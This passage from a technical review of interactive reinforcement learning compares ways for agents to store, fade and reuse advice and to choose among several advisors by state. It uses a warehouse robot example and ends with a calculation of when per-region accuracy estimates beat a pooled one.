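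They tested the method on a simulated office floor of 24 × 21 squares, where a robot earned a reward for reaching a goal. All the old policies were optimal for their own goals. Reusing one whose goal was in the same room as the new goal raised the average discounted reward to about 0.2 within 400 episodes. Two policies for very different goals kept it below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch. Like the warehouse advisor's rules, these two policies were right only in the setting they came from.

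Because ψ resets, a bad old policy keeps interfering as long as the agent reuses it. Fernández and Veloso therefore added PRQ-Learning, which decides at the start of each episode whether to reuse an old policy, and which one. It keeps an average reward W for each old policy and for the new one, and chooses among them with probability proportional to e^(τW). The parameter τ starts at 0 and grows by 0.05 per episode. If reusing an old policy averages a reward of 0.15 and the new policy averages 0.25, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to choose the new one after 200 episodes and about 150 times as likely after 1,000. When none of the old policies suited the new task, the agent did about as well as one that learned from scratch by always taking the action with the highest Q-value.

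But W is an average over the whole policy, so a policy that works in four zones and fails in the fifth gets a single score. Fernández and Veloso (2012), in *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning*, stress that the agent mixes old and new actions step by step, so nobody has to specify where an old policy should take over or stop. This saves the designer work, but nothing makes the agent stop reusing the old policy when it enters the fifth zone.

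### One probability for a whole memory

Bignold and colleagues applied the method to advice in 2021. Their agent stores each recommendation with the state in which the advisor gave it, an approach they call persistent advice. The agent always follows a new recommendation on the step when it receives it. On later visits to that state, it repeats the recommended action with a probability that starts at 80%, and otherwise makes an ε-greedy choice.

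The same reuse probability applies to all stored advice, regardless of its age, and falls by 5% per episode. The paper does not specify whether this means subtracting five percentage points, which would end reuse after 16 episodes, or multiplying by 0.95, which would leave the probability at about 35% by then. With five-point steps, the probability is down to 10% in the 15th episode, so if a good recommendation arrives then, the agent follows it once and rarely repeats it.

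In Mountain Car, Bignold and colleagues compared this agent with one that always repeated stored advice. The simulated advisor was 94.87% accurate and gave advice on 47.3% of steps, both values taken from their human trial. Both agents immediately did better than an unaided Q-learner. The agent that always repeated advice then got worse as mistakes accumulated in its memory, until the car could no longer build up enough speed to leave the valley. The agent with fading reuse stayed ahead of both the others. A typical memory held about 255 recommendations, of which about 13 would be wrong at this accuracy. Evidently, wrong advice in a few states can block the car if the agent follows it every time.

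Bignold and colleagues ran that comparison with only this advisor. With more and less accurate advisors, they instead compared agents that discarded each piece of advice after one use with agents that stored advice and let it fade. The table shows the average number of times the advisor gave advice per experiment.

| Advisor | Accuracy | Times advised, discarding agent | Times advised, storing agent | Which agent did better |
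|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends actions | 100% | 54,083 | 253 | Equal |
| Recommends actions | 94.9% | 134,590 | 255 | Storing |
| Recommends actions | 47.4% | 193,170 | 63 | Discarding |
| Evaluates actions | 100% | 58,355 | 668 | Discarding, slightly |
| Evaluates actions | 48.5% | 486,503 | 117 | Storing |
| Evaluates actions | 24.2% | 500,499 | 47 | Neither solved the task |

Storing advice saved the advisor much work, and with the 94.9% accurate advisor the storing agent learned almost as fast as with a perfect one. With the 47.4% accurate advisor, storing did harm because the agent kept repeating mistakes. The advisor could not correct them because the experimenters let him advise a storing agent only once per state.

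The comparison does not isolate the effect of reuse, because the discarding agents followed live advice for the whole run while the storing agents gradually stopped using theirs. This matters most for the evaluator who was right 48.5% of the time. The storing agent he advised still learned faster than an unaided one, which Bignold and colleagues credit to both the stored advice and the agent's ability to disregard it later. But the storing agent may have beaten the discarding agent simply because it received 117 verdicts instead of 486,503. A discarding agent whose advisor gradually stopped giving advice would have been a fairer comparison.

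### A clock or a count of visits

Each state can also have its own reuse probability. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) set a state's probability to 1 when advice arrives there and multiply it by a constant ρ (rho) each time the agent reuses that advice, regardless of what happens in other states.

Suppose the warehouse robot has stored its advisor's rule to enter every aisle from the north, which is right in the four old zones and wrong in the fifth. The robot starts with an 80% probability of following the rule. If the probability decays with time, it falls by five percentage points at the end of each day, for all aisles at once. If it decays with visits, each aisle has its own probability, which starts at 80% and falls by five points each time the robot enters that aisle. The table shows how often, on average, the robot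 would follow the rule in an aisle it entered for the first time on the given day and used 100 times that day.

| Aisle | Advice there | Clock | Count of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old zone, day 1 | Right | 80 | 7 |
| Fifth zone, day 1 | Wrong | 80 | 7 |
| Old zone, day 21 | Right | 0 | 7 |
| Fifth zone, day 21 | Wrong | 0 | 7 |

If the probability falls with each visit and the robot first reaches the fifth zone on day 21, it trusts the advisor too much, following the wrong rule with 80% probability at the first entrance. If the probability fell with time instead, the robot would ignore the rule by then, but it would also ignore good advice about an aisle in an old zone that it had not used before. On day 1, lowering the probability with time does more harm in the fifth zone than lowering it with each visit, because the robot repeats the mistake about 80 times before the probability falls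 at all.

Each method gives the same numbers for right and wrong advice on the same day. A count of visits measures how well the robot knows an aisle, but it cannot show whether an aisle that is new to the robot is also new to the advisor.

Zhu and colleagues' version has a further weakness: the probability falls more and more slowly, because it falls only when the agent reuses the advice. With ρ = 0.95, the agent will have reused a piece of advice about 36 times after 100 visits and will still reuse it on about 16% of visits. If the probability fell on every visit, it would be below 1% by then. Zhu and colleagues also tried giving each state a fixed number of reuses, which limits how often the agent can repeat a mistake. In all their methods, reuse stops in every state once the agent has used up its budget for requesting advice.

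In another method from Zhu and colleagues, the agent tries to judge the advice, keeping a recommendation only if the Q-value of the recommended action rises after the agent takes it. This would fail in Bignold and colleagues' Mountain Car setup, where Q-values start at 0, each step has a reward of −1 and the learning rate is 0.25. The first update would lower any action's Q-value to −0.25 unless the car reached the goal on that step, so the agent would discard both correct and incorrect advice. Zhu and colleagues report that reusing advice significantly sped up learning in Mario and two multi-agent games.

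Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, had already objected to a probability that is uniform across all states, since a teacher may be more confident in some than in others. Their teacher is a program that has trained on the same task, and both teacher and student count how many times they have updated their Q-values in each state. The teacher gives no advice in a state it has never updated. Elsewhere it advises with probability

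p(s) = the smaller of ψ and 1 − c_student(s) / (c_teacher(s) + d)

where the c's are the two counts and d is a delay that makes advice last longer. With d = 0, a teacher with 30 updates in a state advises a student with 6 updates there up to 80% of the time, and stops when the student also reaches 30.

This rule makes limited use of the advisor's experience as well as the learner's. If the student is new to a state, the fraction is zero and the teacher advises with the full probability ψ, whether the teacher has updated that state once or a thousand times. The teacher's experience mainly determines how long the advice lasts. The rule distinguishes most sharply between some experience and none, so it would at least stop the warehouse advisor from giving advice in the fifth zone if someone had counted where he had worked.

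Torrey and Taylor tested teachers that had trained for only 20 episodes. In a maze, students learned about as fast as with a uniform probability while receiving about one hundredth as much advice. In Mountain Car, they learned significantly faster. One reason they suggest is that teachers could quickly stop advising in common states while still helping in rare ones.

### Rules that cover many states

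The agents described so far reuse advice only in the states where the advisor gave it, unless they have a complete old policy. To cover more states, Bignold and colleagues also stored advice as rules. A single reuse probability again applies to all the rules. It starts at 80% and falls each episode.

Using rules greatly reduced how often the advisor had to give advice. In Mountain Car, agents with two rules learned about as well as agents with 254 separate recommendations. In the simulated driving task, two rules were about as effective as 232 recommendations, and agents with either kind of advice did better than agents learning alone. The driving rules were to turn away from obstacles, which prevents collisions but is sometimes wrong because the fastest route can run close to an obstacle. The agent therefore had to learn when to ignore the rules.

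Fading may not always be enough to stop stored advice from harming the agent. When the advisor covered only a few states at the bottom of the Mountain Car valley, the agents ended up behaving worse than an unaided learner. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the reuse probability fell too slowly. That explanation seems incomplete, because they had designed the advice in those states to be optimal, and repeating correct advice should not make an agent worse.

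A rule also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose each piece of advice has a 5% chance of being wrong. A memory of 255 separate recommendations will usually contain about a dozen mistakes scattered across the task. If two rules each cover half the states instead, both will be right about 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time at least half the states will have bad advice. The average share of states with bad advice is 5% in both cases. A rule whose condition is too broad, like the one about north entrances, adds further mistakes.

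Bignold and colleagues let the advisor correct rules by adding exceptions. If he disagrees with the action the agent intends to take, the program shows him the current state next to the state for which he gave the earlier rule. He names a difference between them, and the new rule applies only where that difference holds. This works well for an advisor who can recognise the mistake. But the warehouse advisor would agree with the robot's plan to enter a fifth-zone aisle from the north, so he would add no exception.

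Counting uses instead of episodes would not solve the problem if the robot kept one count for the whole rule rather than one for each state. Most of the drop in reuse probability would come from uses in the four old zones, where the rule is good. By the time the robot reached the fifth zone, it would rarely follow the rule anywhere, including in the zones where the rule is right.

### Clusters of similar states

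In many robot tasks, the state consists of continuous measurements or camera images, so the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021) therefore uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group similar states into a chosen number of clusters. With this method, called broad-persistent advice, the agent stores advice for a cluster and can reuse it in any state in that cluster.

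The paper gives two different schedules for reducing the probability of reusing advice. In the text, the probability starts at 80% and falls by 5% per step. If that means five percentage points, it would reach zero after 16 steps, before the agent had finished many of its episodes. In the pseudocode, the agent reuses advice with probability ε, the rate at which it would otherwise explore at random. This probability starts at 1 and decays by a factor of 0.99. The agent therefore never takes a random action in a cluster with stored advice. Both schedules use one probability for the whole memory, and its decline does not depend on the cluster.

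The clusters were very coarse, with three for Cartpole and four for a robot that crossed a room using camera images. A Cartpole cluster can include states where the pole leans left and states where it leans right, which may need pushes in opposite directions. Even so, with a 94.9% accurate advisor, the agent that reused advice learned Cartpole about 100 episodes sooner than one that discarded it. The agent that reused advice was also slightly faster in the robot task. Cartpole has only two actions, so a 47.4% accurate advisor is slightly worse than choosing at random. With that advisor, neither agent solved Cartpole, and both did worse than an unaided learner.

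Nguyen and colleagues explain that their agent remembers advice for only a few steps, which probably limited the damage from coarse clusters. They warn that keeping advice longer with so few clusters could give the agent many wrong suggestions and prevent it from converging. Cruz, Bignold and colleagues (2022) bring together the work on rules and clusters in *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* and repeat that performance depends heavily on how accurately the agent generalises. Their reuse probability again starts at 80% and "decays over time" for the whole memory, but they do not say how quickly.

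### Finding similar states with an encoder

*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) replaces the clusters with an encoder, a neural network that turns the last 16 states into a short list of numbers. The encoder first learns to predict a teacher program's actions. During reinforcement learning, the agent stores each piece of advice with the encoder's numbers for that moment. When no live advice is available, it selects up to five stored moments with similar numbers. If their advice agrees closely enough, the agent takes a majority vote for discrete actions or an average for continuous ones.

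Here each stored piece of advice has its own reuse rate, and the agent averages the rates of the pieces it selects. The rates start at 80% and fall more slowly than in the earlier cluster method. The paper does not specify whether they fall with time or with use.

The experiments covered Cartpole, a version of it with continuous actions called Inverted Pendulum, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, and a version of Ant that hides two of the robot's velocity measurements. The main advisor was always right and gave advice half the time. The table shows how often, on average, agents reused advice. LSTM and Mamba are two types of network for processing sequences.

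| Memory | Cartpole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant, hidden velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact states | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| LSTM encoder | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Mamba encoder | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

Agents with an encoder improved faster early in training, especially in the Ant task with hidden velocities. However, their rewards in Inverted Pendulum later declined, which the paper attributes to averaging unsuitable advice. In Ant, reusing advice from less similar moments also gave a faster start but later kept the agent from converging. Some of the early advantage may come from training the encoder on the teacher's actions, which gave these agents help that the cluster method did not have.

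When the advisor's accuracy in Ant fell to 90%, the method was still sensitive to the errors, because the encoder matches similar moments regardless of whether the advice in them was good. An advisor whose accuracy varies by state could cause a more serious problem. The encoder learns to treat moments as similar when the teacher acts similarly in them. If it trained on the warehouse advisor's choices, it would tend to group aisle entrances in the fifth zone with those in the old zones, because he enters from the north in all of them. The robot would then reuse his good advice from the old zones in the states where it is wrong.

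## Choosing among several advisors in each state

An agent with one advisor can ignore him where he is weak, but an agent with several can follow another who is better there. Suppose the warehouse advisor, who is right 95% of the time in the four old zones and 30% in the fifth, is joined by a colleague who is right 60% of the time in the old zones and 95% in the fifth. His average is 82% and hers is 67%. A robot that uses only these averages always follows him and gets correct advice 82% of the time, but choosing the better advisor in each zone would raise that to 95%.

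The methods of Yamagata et al. and Erskine et al. can't choose among advisors state by state, because they keep a single accuracy for each advisor across all states. Most methods that can do so compare advisors by the reward the agent gets from following them.

### Following the best advisor or looking one step ahead

In *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) ask what an agent with several imperfect advisors should aim for. They write V^k(s) for the value of following advisor k from state s until the end of the episode. The single best advisor is the one with the highest value at the start of the episode.

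The max-following policy obeys whichever advisor has the highest value in the current state, then chooses again in the next one. The max-aggregation policy looks one step ahead. It takes the action with the highest

r(s, a) + f_max(s′)

where f_max(s′) is the highest V^k(s′) among the advisors, averaged over the possible next states if chance plays a part. This action may be one that no advisor recommends.

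Cheng and colleagues give an example with two advisors in which an agent earns ½ a point by following either one alone, ¾ by switching between them once, and 1 by switching twice. Following the best single advisor can therefore earn much less than switching between advisors. A fixed random mix of advisors can do badly because one of them is bad. Multiplying the advisors' action probabilities, as Advise does with its two policies, fails if two advisors each give all their probability to a different action, because every product is then zero.

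If the agent knows each advisor's value exactly, max-following and max-aggregation both earn at least as much expected reward as the best advisor from any starting state. After following an advisor for one step, the agent can still expect the rest of that advisor's value if it keeps following the same advisor. Max-following switches only to an advisor whose value in the new state is at least as high, so switching never lowers the total reward the agent can expect. Max-aggregation chooses an action that is at least as good as max-following's, measured by the immediate reward plus the highest advisor value in the next state, on average.

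Neither policy always beats the other. Suppose one advisor always recommends left, another always recommends right, and the agent earns points only at the end of its route.

| Route | Points, case A | Points, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 5 | 5 |
| Left, right, left | 10 | 10 |
| Left, right, right | 7 | 7 |
| Right, left | 8 | 4 |
| Right, right | 4 | 6 |

In case A, the left advisor is worth 5 at the start and the right advisor 4, so max-following goes left. At the next turn the right advisor is worth 7 and the left advisor 5, so max-following goes right. It then goes left for 10 points. Max-aggregation compares the best advisor's value after each first move, which is 7 after going left and 8 after going right, so it goes right and ends with 8 points.

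In case B, the right advisor is worth 6 at the start and the left advisor 5, so max-following goes right and earns 6. Under max-aggregation, the value is 7 for going left and 6 for going right, so the agent goes left and earns 10. Both policies can miss the best route because the values are calculated as if one advisor will stay in charge until the end, while earning the 10 points requires another switch.

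If one advisor is best in every state, max-following copies that advisor, whereas max-aggregation can still improve on it. Cheng and colleagues use max-aggregation in their algorithm, MAMBA, partly because it doesn't require the agent to observe the advisors' actions.

MAMBA has to estimate the advisors' values, and it runs two episodes in each round of learning. In one, the agent follows its own policy until a random step, then hands control to a randomly chosen advisor. The rewards that follow are used to improve the estimate of that advisor's value. In the other, the agent keeps control and uses the estimated f_max to improve its policy. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how far ahead the agent looks, from a single step at 0 to ordinary reinforcement learning at 1.

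Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks, using partly trained neural networks as advisors. Their scores ranged from 9 to 87 in CartPole and from 776 to 1,051 in Ant. With a single advisor in CartPole, an agent that looked only one step ahead outperformed that advisor but did not reach the optimal score. MAMBA worked best with its λ parameter set to 0.9 and worst with it set to 0.5.

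Adding advisors that were weaker overall than the best one often improved learning, which suggests that they were stronger in some states. But Cheng and colleagues did not identify the states where each advisor was strong. The improvement might also have another explanation, since the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and optimistic values can help an agent explore. The benefit of extra advisors shrank in the more complex tasks, where the agent had to spread a fixed number of episodes over more values.

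### Two-level Q-learning

Two-level Q-learning (Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a table to choose an advisor. *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) explains how the method works and extends it to tasks with several learning agents.

The low table holds ordinary Q-values for actions. For each state, the high table holds one value for each advisor and one for the agent's own policy. The agent usually picks the highest entry in the high table and occasionally picks at random. If it picks an advisor, it takes his recommended action. If it picks its own policy, it makes an ε-greedy choice from the low table. It then updates the low table by Q-learning and synchronises the high table with it:

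high(s, advisor) ← low(s, the advisor's action)

high(s, own policy) ← max low(s, a)

The entry for the agent's own policy is a maximum over all actions, so the entry for an advisor the agent has just tested can equal it but never exceed it. An advisor's entry can be higher only if the agent has not tested that advisor yet or the entry is out of date.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues object that synchronising evaluates an advisor as if the agent switched to its own policy after one step, and that policy is poor early in training. Suppose the warehouse robot loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for a delivery three steps away, all entries start at 0, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Following a good advisor all the way is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 ≈ 5.4 points. But after the robot takes his advice once, the low entry for that action is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, and synchronising copies this into his high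 entry. The entry for the robot's own policy stays at 0 because the robot has not tried the other actions, so it now ranks its own untrained policy above the good advisor.

The robot may no longer need its advisors by the time it can judge them properly. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also object that an agent with no evaluations to guide it may need many tries to find the right advisor.

Their version, MA-TLQL, drops the synchronisation and gives each advisor a separate value. Leaving out the other agents' actions, which the full formula includes, the update is

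high(s, k) ← high(s, k) + α [ r + γ high(s′, k) − high(s, k) ]

This estimates the value of following advisor k. In the delivery example, the estimate also falls to −0.5 at first, but it rises towards 5.4 as the robot repeats the trip under the advisor's guidance, however bad the robot's own policy is.

The agent's own policy no longer has an entry in the high table. Instead, the agent follows an advisor with a reuse probability that falls steadily to zero, an idea Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues take from Fernández and Veloso. The choice of advisor therefore depends on the state, but the probability of following any advisor at all depends only on how long the agent has trained.

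Separate values underrate an advisor who is worth obeying for only one step, as DRoP's scores do in the junction example. They therefore suit a beginner better, while synchronised values are better for an agent that already has a good policy.

### A vote that fades with experience

MA-TLQL does not simply follow the advisor with the highest value, because early estimates are unreliable. It holds a vote among the recommended actions:

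vote(a) = highest value among a's supporters + (1 / visits to s) × sum of the other supporters' values

Suppose one advisor with a value of 6 recommends left, and two with values of 4 and 3 recommend right. On the first visit to the state, left gets 6 and right gets 4 + 3 = 7, so the agent goes right. On the second visit, the 3 counts as 1.5, so right gets 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 and the agent goes left. The agent therefore follows the majority in states it has rarely seen and the best individual advisor in familiar ones.

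As with reuse probabilities, the agent cannot learn what the advisors know by counting its own visits to a state. If three advisors have worked only in the old warehouse zones and a fourth advisor knows the fifth zone, a majority vote may send the robot into an aisle there from the wrong end on its early visits.

The formula also fails when values are negative, because each extra supporter then lowers an action's vote. If left has one supporter with a value of −6 and right has two with values of −3 and −4, right loses on the first visit by −7 to −6. Yet both of right's supporters have higher values than left's.

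### Tests with specialist advisors

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested their method in three environments, using four advisors in each and repeating the experiments 30 times. In Pommerman, players try to eliminate each other with bombs, and an agent earns 1 point for winning and loses 1 for losing. Agents trained for 50,000 games and then played 1,000 without advice. In Pursuit, eight agents chase 30 randomly moving targets. The agents trained for 2,000 episodes and then played 100 without advice.

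The third environment, Predator-Prey, has eight predators and eight prey. The predators trained for 12,000 episodes and played another 100. They used MA-TLAC, a version of the method that lets each agent act on only its own observations.

The table gives p-values for the advantage over the strongest competing method and, where available, over the advisors.

| Environment | Advisors | Against the next-best method | Against the advisors |
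|---|---|---|---|
| Pommerman, one against one | Ranked from good to random | p < 0.01 | p < 0.11 against the best |
| Pommerman, one against one | Each good at a different skill | p < 0.02 | p < 0.05 against the average |
| Pommerman, one against one | Ranked, some skills missing | p < 0.02 | p < 0.05 against the best |
| Pommerman, one against one | Each good at a different skill, some skills missing | p < 0.04 | p < 0.05 |
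| Pommerman, two against two | Ranked from good to random | p < 0.04 | p < 0.03 against the average, no better than the best |
| Pursuit | Networks trained for 500 to 2,000 episodes | p < 0.03 | – |
| Predator-Prey | Networks trained for 1,000 to 12,000 episodes | p < 0.04 | – |

The specialist advisors in Pommerman come closest to the uneven competence that state-dependent models are meant to handle. One could teach an agent to escape an enemy, for example, and another to collect useful items, but outside their specialities they gave more or less random advice. The agent still learned to win more often than its advisors did on average.

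The comparison with other methods doesn't isolate the value of choosing an advisor by state, though. CHAT and ADMIRAL-DM (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*) work with a single advisor. To use them with four, the experimenters picked an action at random, weighted by how many advisors recommended it. They didn't include the natural control, an agent that learns one score per advisor for the whole game.

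Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues added each of their changes to two-level Q-learning separately. With ranked advisors, separate advisor values helped most. With specialists, separate values and tracking the opponent's actions both helped considerably, but voting helped only a little because the advisors rarely agreed. The full method beat every partial version in both cases.

### Weighting sources by what they predict

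Judging an advisor by reward is slow if the reward comes only at the end of an episode. In *Contextual Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains via Deep Mixtures-of-Experts*, Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020) judge each source of advice by how well it predicts the next state. Each source is an earlier task with a learned policy and a model of its dynamics (what happens after each action). The earlier tasks share sub-goals with the new one, but their dynamics differ.

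A neural network reads the current state and gives each source i a weight w_i(s), with the weights adding up to 1. After the agent takes action a and lands in s′, Bayes' rule gives the weights that the network should move towards:

new weight of i ∝ w_i(s) × P_i(s′ | s, a)

Here P_i is the probability that source i's model gave to what happened. Suppose a robot starts with equal weights on a source that learned on rough floors and one that learned on slippery floors. The robot pushes off and moves a short way. The rough-floor model gave this outcome a probability of 0.8, and the slippery-floor model gave it 0.2, so the target weights are 80% and 20%. The network's output moves only part of the way toward these targets, but the update also changes the weights for similar states. If the robot finds a slippery patch elsewhere, the weights there can shift toward the slippery-floor source.

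In an earlier method from 2018, Gimelfarb and colleagues used one set of weights for the whole task. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, the experts propose reward functions, some of them inaccurate, and the agent combines these functions by Bayesian reasoning. A single set of weights cannot represent a source that is right in only one place. If each of four sources correctly models a different room and the agent spends equal time in all four, the weights would settle at about 25% per source, so about three quarters of the weight in every room would go to the wrong sources.

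This is much like Gimelfarb and colleagues' 2020 maze, a 30 × 30 grid with four rooms and one source for each. An agent that used only one source had not converged after 200,000 steps. In their version of CartPole, the force on the cart varied with its position between about 5 and 75, as if the track had rough and slippery patches. One source had learned with a force of 5, one with a force of 75, and one with a pole twice as long. In a simulated moon landing, one source had learned to hover, one to land, and one to land a craft with a tenth of the mass. The agent received rewards only at the end of each episode.

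In all three tasks, the network learned to favour different sources in different states. Gimelfarb and colleagues used its weights in two ways. With MAPSE, the agent sometimes picks a source at random according to the weights and follows its policy. With MARS, the agent gets a bonus based on how the total weight of the sources that recommend its action changes from one step to the next. They chose this form of bonus because it preserves the optimal policy.

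MARS beat every other method tested. MAPSE beat a method that ignored the state when choosing sources, but it beat CAPS, an earlier state-dependent method, only in the moon-landing task. Both new methods use the same kind of weights, so the difference in their results shows that an agent needs a good way to use advice as well as a good way to judge its advisors.

A source with an accurate model can still have a poor policy, so good predictions do not guarantee good advice. The weights must add up to 1, so if every source is wrong in a given state, the least bad one still gets most of the weight. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by adding a model of the new task to the mixture, but they did not test the idea. A person who only recommends actions provides no predictions to check, so the warehouse robot would have to ask its advisor what he expects to happen when it enters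 an aisle from the north.

### Deciding whom to test

MAMBA picks advisors at random, so it spends as many episodes on a hopeless advisor as on a promising one. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, propose MAPS, which hands control to the advisor with the highest

estimated value + √(2H² ln(2/δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, N is how often the agent has tested this advisor from this state, and δ is a small number, such as 0.05. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks with each test.

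Suppose episodes last 10 steps, with at most 1 point per step. An advisor with an estimated value of 8 after 100 tests gets a bonus of 2.7, for a score of 10.7. A second advisor with an estimated value of 5 after four tests gets a bonus of 13.6, for a score of 18.6, so the agent tests this one next. If the second advisor's estimate stays at 5, the agent returns to the first once it has tested the second 23 times in total. Because this is a lot of testing for a single state, MAPS handles tasks with continuous states by training several networks to predict each advisor's value and using their disagreement as the bonus.

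Liu and colleagues calculate that MAPS needs on the order of K + H² log K tests to find the best of K advisors in a state, compared with K × H² log K for random selection, if differences between the advisors' values are ignored. But the full formula has a term for each advisor that grows as that advisor's value approaches the best one's, so MAPS saves the most tests when some advisors are clearly bad. If all the others trail the best by the same small amount, MAPS has to test each of them often too.

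A variant called MAPS-SE also decides where to test advisors, leaving the agent in control until it reaches a state where the most promising advisor's value is sufficiently uncertain. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) presents RPI, an algorithm that adds the agent's own policy to the candidates. These methods differ in how they use the episode that MAMBA devotes to testing advisors.

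| Method | When the agent stops following its own policy | Who finishes the episode |
|---|---|---|
| MAMBA | At a random step | A random advisor |
| MAPS | At a random step | The advisor with the highest value plus bonus |
| MAPS-SE | In a state with enough uncertainty | The advisor with the highest value plus bonus |
| RPI | At a random step, unless its own policy wins the comparison | The advisor with the highest value plus bonus, or the agent itself |

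RPI scores each advisor by adding the uncertainty to its estimated value, but scores the agent's own policy more cautiously by subtracting the uncertainty. Suppose the agent's policy has an estimated value of 7 with an uncertainty of 2, and an advisor has a value of 5 with an uncertainty of 1. The agent scores 7 − 2 = 5 and the advisor scores 5 + 1 = 6, so the advisor takes over. Once the agent's uncertainty falls to 0.5, its score is 6.5 and it keeps control.

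RPI also includes the agent's own value in the maximum it uses to improve the policy. In states where an advisor has the highest value, the agent imitates that advisor, and where its own value is highest, it uses ordinary reinforcement learning. RPI ignores an advisor's value if the estimate is too uncertain.

MAPS outperformed MAMBA, the best advisor and a learner without advisors in three of four simulated control tasks, all except Walker-walk. Each task had three advisors. In Cheetah-run, one was good, one mediocre and one bad. MAPS soon chose the good one most of the time, while MAMBA kept dividing its tests about equally among the three. This explains why MAPS learned faster, but a method that looked for the single best advisor would have shown the same preference. MAPS-SE did better still in the same task, though Liu and colleagues warn that its uncertainty threshold needs some tuning.

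RPI had the best results in all eight tasks of its own tests, which also used three advisors per task. In most tasks with frequent rewards, the unaided learner overtook the methods that relied on imitation, but it learned much more slowly where rewards were rare. RPI did well in both kinds of task because it could use the advisors early on and its own experience later. Accounting for uncertainty when choosing who should finish the episode improved RPI's results by 40% overall.

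The RPI experiments also provide some evidence that the advisors complemented each other. In Cartpole, the agent scored 645 with all three advisors and less than 600 with any one of them alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the advisors' different strengths in different states, which they had tried to create by saving the advisors at different points in training. They did not compare this agent with one that gave each advisor a single value for the whole task, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing by state.

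## How much evidence a state-dependent model needs

Estimating an advisor's competence separately in each region can make the estimates worse, because each one is based on fewer observations. A short calculation shows when separate estimates are better.

### One estimate or several

Suppose the warehouse robot can check some of its advisor's labels, for instance by using the later reward to tell whether a move was right. It makes N checks, split evenly across k regions. It can pool them into one estimate of the advisor's accuracy, or estimate the accuracy in each region from that region's N/k checks. The better method is the one with the lower mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimates and the true accuracies.

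The advisor's accuracy varies between regions with variance τ² (tau squared). The result of each check also varies by chance. If he is right with probability c in a region, a single check there has variance c(1 − c), and v is the average of this variance over the regions.

Averaging n checks divides their variance by n. A separate estimate uses N/k checks, so its error is, on average,

separate error = v / (N/k) = kv/N

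The pooled estimate uses all N checks, which reduces the error due to chance to v/N. But it estimates his overall average, so it also misses each region's accuracy by that region's distance from the average. The mean of these squared distances is τ²:

pooled error = v/N + τ²

Separate estimates have the lower error if kv/N is less than v/N + τ², which means

τ² > (k − 1)v / N

More checks reduce v/N but leave τ² unchanged. If an advisor's competence varies between states, separate estimates therefore become more accurate than a single pooled estimate once the number of checks, N, exceeds (k − 1)v/τ².

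In the warehouse, the advisor's accuracy is 13 points above his average of 82% in four zones and 52 points below it in the fifth, so τ² = (4 × 0.13² + 0.52²)/5 = 0.0676. The average variance of a check is v = (4 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.70)/5 = 0.08. Separate estimates are therefore more accurate than a single estimate after 4 × 0.08/0.0676 = 4.7 checks, which rounds up to five in practice.

| Advisor's accuracy | Regions | τ² | v | Checks needed |
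|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% in four zones, 30% in the fifth | 5 | 0.0676 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 95% in 320 states, 30% in the other 80 | 400 | 0.0676 | 0.08 | about 473 |
| 83% in four zones, 78% in the fifth | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.1472 | about 1,472 |

In the last case the robot loses little by pooling, because a perfect estimate of the average would typically be only two points off in each zone.

Separate estimates can still be poor after passing the threshold. With five checks, each zone has one, so every estimate is either 0% or 100%. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 28 points, against 29 for the pooled estimate. After 100 checks, it is 6 points for separate estimates and 26 for the pooled one. Reducing the typical error of separate estimates to ten points takes eight checks per region, which is 40 for the five zones but 3,200 for the 400 states. The accuracy maps from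 the Mountain Car trial were based on a total of about 183 pieces of advice, far fewer than 3,200.

For right-or-wrong labels, the robot mainly needs to know whether the advisor's accuracy is above or below 50%. If it judges the fifth zone by the majority of its checks there, it is wrong 30% of the time with one check, 16% with five and 8% with eleven. If it instead uses an accurate pooled estimate of 82%, it is wrong about that zone every time.

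The checks also have to be reliable, independent and drawn from the zones being estimated. Ten checks on aisle entrances may test the same mistaken belief ten times. If only five of 100 checks come from the fifth zone, the estimate of the advisor's accuracy there will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. That is still much closer than a pooled estimate, which would be about 92% for an advisor who is right 30% of the time in that zone. A zone without checks has no estimate of its own.

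### Between the two extremes

The robot can also start from the pooled estimate and move part of the way towards each zone's own result. The share of the distance that gives the lowest error is

τ² / (τ² + (k − 1)v/N)

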